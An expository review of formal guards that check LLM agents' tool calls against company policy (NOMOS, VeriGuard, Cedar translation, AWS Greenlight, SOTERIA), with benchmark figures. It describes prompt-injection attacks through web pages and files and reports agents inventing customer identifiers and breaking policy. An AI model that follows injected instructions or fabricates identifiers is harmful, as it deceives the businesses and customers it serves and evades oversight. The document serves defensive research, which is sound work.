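The checks examine each rule separately, so they can miss a deadlock between two rules. If one rule blocks tool A until tool B has run, and another blocks B until A has run, neither tool can run. Yu and colleagues wrote a pair of rules that deadlocks and passes every check. Searching the whole rule set for cycles, as Lola's checker does with its equations, would presumably find such pairs.

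### A rule that reverses its sentence

A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passes the static checks because its condition, tool and arguments all exist and fit together.

NOMOS found the error by replaying the rule on recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The compiler had attached the same condition to a tool that reactivates a phone line. There it refused none of 44 calls, so only its use on payment requests needed repair.

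Replay needs no test suite and no further calls to a language model, but it cannot detect rules that let violations through, only rules that refuse too much. It misses even some of these, because it flags a rule only when the rule refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. It flagged nothing in the airline and retail domains, where the basic economy rule stayed in place.

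### What the gate believes

The gate records facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. An attacker may use a web page to persuade the agent that the customer has approved a transfer, but the gate ignores what the agent writes. Each customer confirmation covers only one change, whereas under Dogwood's simpler policy the agent could use the same confirmation twice for the share sale.

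If a rule requires a confirmation and the gate has no record of one, the gate blocks the call, but if a rule forbids a call under some condition and the gate has no record of that condition, the call goes ahead. The compiler therefore writes clauses about confirmation or authorization as requirements rather than prohibitions when it can.

The rules contain no code, so the gate only goes through a short list. It always finishes if the hand-written conditions finish, and each decision takes microseconds.

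Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, since a gate would naturally do well if they scored it with its own:

| | No guard | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that violated the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Airline: tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail: changes that violated the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
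| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Retail: tasks completed without a violation | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The differences in the share of tasks completed could be due to chance, but the airline agent became significantly more consistent when it repeated a task two to four times. A forbidden change in the airline domain usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so preventing it can allow the agent to complete the task correctly. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 involved two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

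### Python with proofs, and Cedar with two critics

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a Python function that decides whether an action may go ahead. The model also writes a contract stating what must hold before the function runs and what the function guarantees afterwards. The system then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a proof tool for Python. If the proof fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.

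Python allows endless loops, so the language does not guarantee that such a function stops. The paper describes a proved function as certain to terminate, but conditions on what holds before and after a run do not alone rule out an endless run, so the proof tool must also prove that the function stops.

The proof also doesn't show that the contract is right. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to confirm by hand that the contract matches the original request.

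Another weakness is that, when the guard runs, a language model fills in the proved function's arguments from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text is a request to email alex@example.com and someone named Dona. The expected answer includes dona@example.com, which appears nowhere in the text. A proved rule against emailing people outside the company would then check an address the model had guessed.

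Agent Security Bench tests agents against four kinds of attack. Without a defence, between 49.9% and 63.7% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model behind the agent. None succeeded with VeriGuard, or when a language model judged each action against the same security request. Agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard (57.1% to 85.1%) than with the language model as judge (40.2% to 68.3%). When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof, so these results are weak evidence that the proof improves security.

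VeriGuard classified every request correctly on a test of access to intensive-care records. On a test of rules for web agents, it was 95.1% to 97.2% accurate, slightly below the 98.4% of a system that uses a language model as its checker.

The third pipeline, described in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026), produces Cedar policies, whose evaluation always terminates. A language model drafts each Cedar policy from the agent's instructions, the written policy and a schema generated from the tool descriptions. Cedar's tools then reject drafts with syntax errors, unknown attributes, contradictions or rules that can never apply. A second language model judges whether the draft matches the original text, and the first model revises it.

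Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar policies on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, in which agents work with simulated medical records. Another group had written an 88-rule policy for this benchmark and coded 23 of the rules by hand. The Cedar policies blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as a sign that their policies cover more of the 88-rule policy than the hand-coded rules did.

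The figure is hard to interpret because most of these runs were ordinary tasks, and a policy that forbade every change would score 100%. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. An agent might have complied after such a refusal and continued, but recorded runs cannot show this, and the paper does not measure how many tasks agents could still complete. Some of the Cedar rules also came from the other group's program code rather than the written policy.

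| | Language of the rules | Is a rule certain to stop? | What the checks establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Entries chosen from fixed lists | Yes, if the hand-written conditions stop | Each rule can work with the tools it names |
| VeriGuard | Python | Only if the proof covers it | The function fulfils a contract that a model wrote |
| Translation into Cedar | Cedar | Yes | The policy fits the schema and has no contradictions or empty rules |

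### The same steps in AWS's products

AWS sells this combination of a drafting model and a formal check. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends the drafting of rules from ordinary language to cover sequences of actions, with rules such as rate limits and required earlier steps. These drafts need the most care because Cedar's solver cannot check their temporal conditions.

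According to Pogorelec, AWS Greenlight uses a language model to draft policies from company procedures, security standards and business data that the team selects, along with logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for ways to reach resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls the change would block, which resembles NOMOS's replay. After deployment, Greenlight uses records of the agent's activity to propose further changes, which people approve or reject.

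Neither Pogorelec nor CBINEWS names the language of Greenlight's policies. Greenlight can send approved policies to AgentCore's gateway, which accepts Cedar and Dogwood, so it presumably produces one of these. But it also sends them to Strands Box, a separate sandbox for agents, and may use some other form internally. The language affects whether the policies are guaranteed to terminate, what a solver can decide about them, and whether customers can move them to another company's product. AWS had not published any terms for exporting them.

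### Does blocking leave the agent stranded?

A gate is of little use if the agent cannot finish its work after the gate blocks an action. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocking stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation.

The study used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, worked on each task three times in each of three arrangements, for 2,970 runs in total. In the first arrangement, the agent acted without a guard. In the second, the same model also made a plan and reviewed each action against general criteria before it took effect. The third added the company's rules to the reviewer's prompt. After a rejection the agent could revise its action, but the system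 accepted the third attempt even if the reviewer objected again.

The reviewer was thus a prompted language model, not a set of formal rules. The results also show that agents rarely completed a task safely even when nothing blocked them. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed without a violation, followed by the percentage completed at all:

| Model and domain | No reviewer | General reviewer | Reviewer with the company's rules |
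|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 of 22.7 | 0.7 of 25.3 | 0.0 of 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0 of 21.2 | 0.0 of 20.0 | 0.6 of 21.5 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 of 28.7 | 5.3 of 26.0 | 4.7 of 25.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6 of 4.9 | 4.4 of 5.5 | 2.9 of 5.5 |

Blocking cannot have caused the low rate of safe completion, because the rate was 0% to 2.6% without it.

The usual violation was an invented identifier. In one retail task, the customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this. Sah and colleagues' audit found invented identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 94% interception rate the paper reports for the same model and domain. Across both arrangements that included a reviewer, it rejected an action only slightly more than once per run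 on average. The reviewer must have missed most of the invented identifiers, so the 94% probably refers to a narrower set of violations.

Rejections alone did not lower task completion much. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in runs with a rejection but no other error, and 21.3% in runs with neither. (Both figures include tasks completed unsafely.) The clearer drawback was the expense of the extra planning and reviewing, which used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text for which users pay.

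Sah and colleagues propose that ordinary code should reject any identifier that no earlier tool call returned. NOMOS applies a similar idea to its facts. Its airline agent completed more tasks with a gate than without one. The two studies use different models and define violations differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Together, the results suggest that the quality of the rules and the agent matters more than blocking itself.

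What the agent learns from a refusal also matters. VeriGuard's developers compared several responses to a forbidden action:

| Response | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the violated rule and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

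An explanation does not help when a legitimate request looks the same as an attack. Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in documents and messages. In its banking tasks, the gate reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In one task, the customer asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The gate blocks the payment because the account number appears only in that file, and an attacker could have put it there. In AgentDojo's other domains, agents often have to act on what they read, and the gate reduced the share of completed tasks by up to 76 percentage points.

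### Checking the whole plan first

A refusal can come too late. If a gate stops the last step of a rebooking, the agent may already have bought the new ticket. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, therefore have the agent write a complete plan, which a proof tool called Dafny checks before the agent calls any tool. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the model proposes this:

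```
look up the reservation
hours = time since booking
if hours <= 24, cancel the reservation
otherwise, refuse
```

The airline also requires the agent to check that the customer has not already flown any part of the trip. Written as a specification, the rule is that every cancellation must come after a check on the same reservation that found no flown flights. Dafny analyzes all paths through the plan and finds one that reaches the cancellation without this check. The planner gets the error and tries again, up to eight times.

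Dafny also checks that each tool receives valid inputs, that every step is reachable, and that at least one option is open at each branch. The last two checks prevent dead ends, but by themselves they would not rule out a plan that loops forever.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so Soteria has a monitor that checks each call against the same specifications. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent receives the remaining steps of the plan and can continue from there.

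A plan can also contain duties that the agent must carry out later. For example, one specification requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate alone cannot enforce this, but Soteria checks in advance that every path to completion includes this read, and checks at the end whether any duty is outstanding.

The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. Its success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative:

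| Success rate | Best alternative | Soteria |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6% | 18.6% |

No run violated a specification, as expected, since the monitor is designed to block any call that would violate one. The gain in completed tasks is better evidence for the method, though it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the proofs. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 44% of the time with an unproved plan, and Gemini 3 Flash 32%. Checking the plans raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate to 46% and left Gemini's unchanged. Reusable partial plans brought the rates to 50% and 38%, and the monitor brought them to 60% and 62%. He and colleagues did not test the monitor with unproved plans, a combination that might have done almost as well.

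Proved plans also cost more when a customer keeps changing the request, because the agent has to plan again at each turn. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without a guard. The long computer tasks need only one plan each, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### How often the meaning survives translation

Soteria's proofs and NOMOS's gate both depend on a correct translation of the written policy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. The figures appear to come from Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark in which models translate descriptions of simple puzzles such as stacking blocks.

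Models probably write guard rules better today than those percentages suggest. They have improved since 2024, and choosing a condition from a list is easier than writing a whole planning problem. Dantas and colleagues also give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* gives a much higher figure, up to 99% verification accuracy, for a service that checks a model's answers, not its tool calls. The figure applies only to unambiguous translations, and the difficult sentences in a company's policy are often ambiguous.

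Missing rules may be a bigger problem than incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a language model wrote rules for robots and similar agents. About 96% of the cases the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe cases. More than half of the violations that NOMOS let through in retail came from policy clauses that had no rule.

Mondl and colleagues argue that people can close this gap, because security engineers can read and audit Cedar policies. The same argument applies to NOMOS, which leaves only ten airline rules to audit, each next to its source. Anyone who compared the rule on overdue bills with its source sentence would probably see that the rule was backwards. Formalising their specifications took He and colleagues only a few hours per domain, including a clause-by-clause check of the written policy for omissions.

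Even so, while auditing their results they found and corrected wrong or missing specifications. The basic economy rule also looks like a faithful copy of the policy sentence it came from, and to notice the problem a reviewer would have to know what else the tool does.

People sometimes disagree about what a policy sentence means. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but it is unclear whether one "yes" covers three changes that the agent has announced together. If it does, the unguarded agent's violation rate falls from 66.3% to 36.8%. Yu and colleagues had a stronger language model judge 159 calls independently, and its judgments differed from those of their hand-written rules on 77. Of these disagreements, 43 were about how to read the confirmation clause. A company has to settle such questions before anyone can judge whether a translation is correct.

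Reviewers can review rules better if they also look at cases. A solver or a replay might show them that a rule would refuse a cabin upgrade to a customer with a basic economy ticket, which they can judge without reading formal notation. But this still takes time, and nobody will review thousands of policies as carefully as ten airline rules. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage audit technology and is an early user of Greenlight, wants to check its agents against that many policies from government agencies, investors and banks.

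Formal checks of the rulebook do not replace this work. The analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right, and that many companies keep their exceptions in the heads of a few experienced employees. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, notes in the same article that a finance department can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. A language model could turn that instruction into a rule about refund amounts, and the rule could pass every static check in this section.
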